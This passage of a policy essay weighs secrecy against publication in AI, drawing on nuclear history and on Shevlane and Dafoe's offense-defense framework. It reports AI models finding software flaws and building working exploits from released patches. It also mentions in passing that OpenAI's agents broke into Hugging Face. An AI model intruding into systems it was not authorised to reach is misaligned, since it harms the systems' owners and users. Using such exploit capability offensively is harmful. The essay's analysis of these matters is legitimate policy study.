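Outsiders also cannot examine what they do not know about. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* observes that the models behind the major products each spend months inside a company before release, out of sight of the public and independent auditors. Protecting methods as well as weights would make matters worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, and the strictest involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. These measures resemble General Groves's, and they would bring back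 the problems Oppenheimer complained of when scientists could not talk to each other.

Warren's assumption gives some support to a short delay before anyone releases a model's weights. It gives much less support to withholding access to a model, because a company that grants access too freely can usually revoke it. Publishing an idea is as irreversible as releasing weights, but so many people may soon have the same idea that suppressing it often prevents little.

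### Companies as judges of their own discoveries

The Fink committee trusted biologists to judge the danger of their own work, and AI companies mostly judge the danger of theirs. The companies know their models best but are often surprised by them. Z.ai, for example, did not intend GLM-5.3's attacks to improve so much. Even a correct judgement about a model may be out of date a few weeks later, since AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested before.

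Unlike Szilard, companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell this motive apart from a concern for safety, as with GPT-4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss both motives and deliberately leave it to others to say which methods deserve protection. In August 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may well have been right, but he was talking about a competitor's product, and his own company's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

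Commercial motives can also lead to too little secrecy. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* criticizes American AI companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" while believing that, before the end of the decade, their technology will be the most powerful weapon America has ever built. Strict security slows research, so a company in a race has good reason to put it off. The commercial motive therefore makes the companies' judgement about secrecy unreliable, and they may keep too little secret as well as too much.

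Independent testing helps, and Boyle had nothing like it when he asked the "wise and skilful" about his mercury. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model at its release but was well behind the best closed American models. AISI reached much the same conclusion. When the two institutes tested the open model Kimi K3 together, it achieved the most serious kind of attack on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20.

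But the testers can only examine what a company shows them. They can measure what a finished model does, but there is no comparable test for a training method or a mathematical discovery. Outsiders still depend on the discoverer for these, and the old assumption is no more reliable here than it was in biology.

### Who gains more from publication

The government officials who objected to the milk paper in 2005 assumed that attackers would gain more from it than defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out when this is true. Writing at Bostrom's Oxford institute soon after the dispute over GPT-2, they noticed that both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI had called its staged release "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan,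 who copied the model, objected that such delays usually last only about a month.

In their framework, what attackers gain depends on two things:

- **Whether they would have had the knowledge anyway**, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers.
- **Whether they can use it.** They have to notice the research, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Some defensive research also helps attackers, as when a description of a detector shows them how to avoid it.

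Publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. The zone is wider for software that runs with one click than for a paper without code, because using the paper takes more skill.

The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more. How many extra people will look for a solution after publication? Does an effective solution exist? How hard is it to get the solution to everyone who needs it?

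A simplified calculation shows why the last two matter. Suppose that nobody repairs a weakness until someone publishes it, and that without publication attackers would discover it often enough to do a fraction *a* of the possible damage. Publication tells all the attackers, but it also leads defenders to repair a fraction *f* of the vulnerable systems, leaving 1 − *f* of the damage. Publishing reduces the harm only if 1 − *f* is less than *a*. If *a* is 0.3, defenders have to repair more than 70 per cent of the systems. A city's vulnerability to a hydrogen bomb can't be repaired, so *f* is close to zero and publication does harm unless every attacker would have found the secret anyway. For software, telling the maker privately is usually better than publishing the weakness or keeping it secret, because repairs can begin while most attackers still don't know about it.

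Shevlane and Dafoe's examples range from software, where *f* is high, to nuclear engineering, where knowing how a centrifuge is designed does not help anyone build a better bunker. A discovery by Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, falls between the two. In 2003 he published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems worldwide.

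Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often more like the locks than the software, because it imitates people. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security and left out the general benefits of science.

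A more doubtful rule of theirs is that researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. This stops each laboratory from using the others as an excuse, as Joliot did, but it only helps if the field might adopt the policy. If a competitor is certain to publish next month, a researcher who ignores that fact will overestimate what silence can achieve.

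Since 2020 AI has become very good at finding flaws in software, the field where Shevlane and Dafoe thought openness worked best. The best example of defenders gaining from this is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla concludes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

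Mozilla has engineers to write fixes and a way to deliver them automatically, but many other projects have neither. Anthropic says Claude found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Someone has to confirm each report, write a fix and test it before users can install it. AI can speed up each of these steps, but it can also keep finding flaws while the people responsible are still fixing the last batch. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain in October.

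Releasing a fix also reveals the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. This used to require rare expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and full attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, on Firefox fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. They produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

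According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This protects them less if an attacker can learn the same thing from the fix itself. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it would help more. As Lambert points out, even a working attack is only part of a crime, since the attackers in this case would still have to lure Firefox users to a website.

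The officials' assumption is therefore false for a flaw that the product's maker can repair everywhere within days, but true for flaws in equipment that nobody updates and for much AI misuse that works by deceiving people. The two sides in the dispute about open models are likewise describing different defenders, those who share a remedy quickly and those who can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic replied that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change its tactics in a week.

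### The quarrel over the nuclear analogy

Several of these assumptions came to AI from the history of nuclear weapons, which many people think is a bad guide. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, governments controlled them almost from the start, and Hiroshima made their danger clear to everyone. AI is a general technology with uses throughout the economy. Private companies build it, software is hard to detect, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is.

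These differences make nuclear secrecy hard to copy for AI. Congress could at least define Restricted Data around atomic weapons and a particular material. A law covering "all data concerning" advanced AI would cover much of modern computing, including work on medicine and on defending software. Enforcing it would also mean watching far more people than worked on reactors in 1946, and many of them are abroad.

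Those who think the analogy is too reassuring start from some of the same differences. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the two technologies because both may have catastrophic and irreversible consequences, but notes that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while AI models spread easily once their weights are out. Kidder argued that the real barrier to a bomb was scarce material, but a model that is ready to run has no equivalent barrier. A copied model can also be used the same day, without the factory that a stolen blueprint requires before it can hurt anyone.

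Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, cited the Soviet spies at Los Alamos to argue that secrecy will not provide much time. Even with security as strict as the Manhattan Project's, he thought, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so researchers should not leave work on AI safety until the last moment. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, concluded from the same period that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. Both arguments support limiting what people build rather than relying on their ability to hide it afterwards.

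Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against its critics. She argues that even without a close resemblance, it can supply concepts, help people anticipate failures and make bold proposals thinkable, and that people also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is reasonable, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, because similarities and differences both count in its favour. Her review also included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so it is better evidence of how the analogy can help people than of how often it misleads them.

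The critics and the advocates of restraint agree on the most important fact, that AI spreads more easily than the bomb did. The critics infer that secrecy will fail. That is compatible with the advocates' inference that restraint has to come before a model's weights leave the company, or before anyone trains it.

Some writers Hatz reviews look for AI's counterpart to uranium in advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. This is the most promising part of the comparison, because training the newest models still takes enormous numbers of chips. Controlling chips protects much less against older models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best AI's performance within a year.
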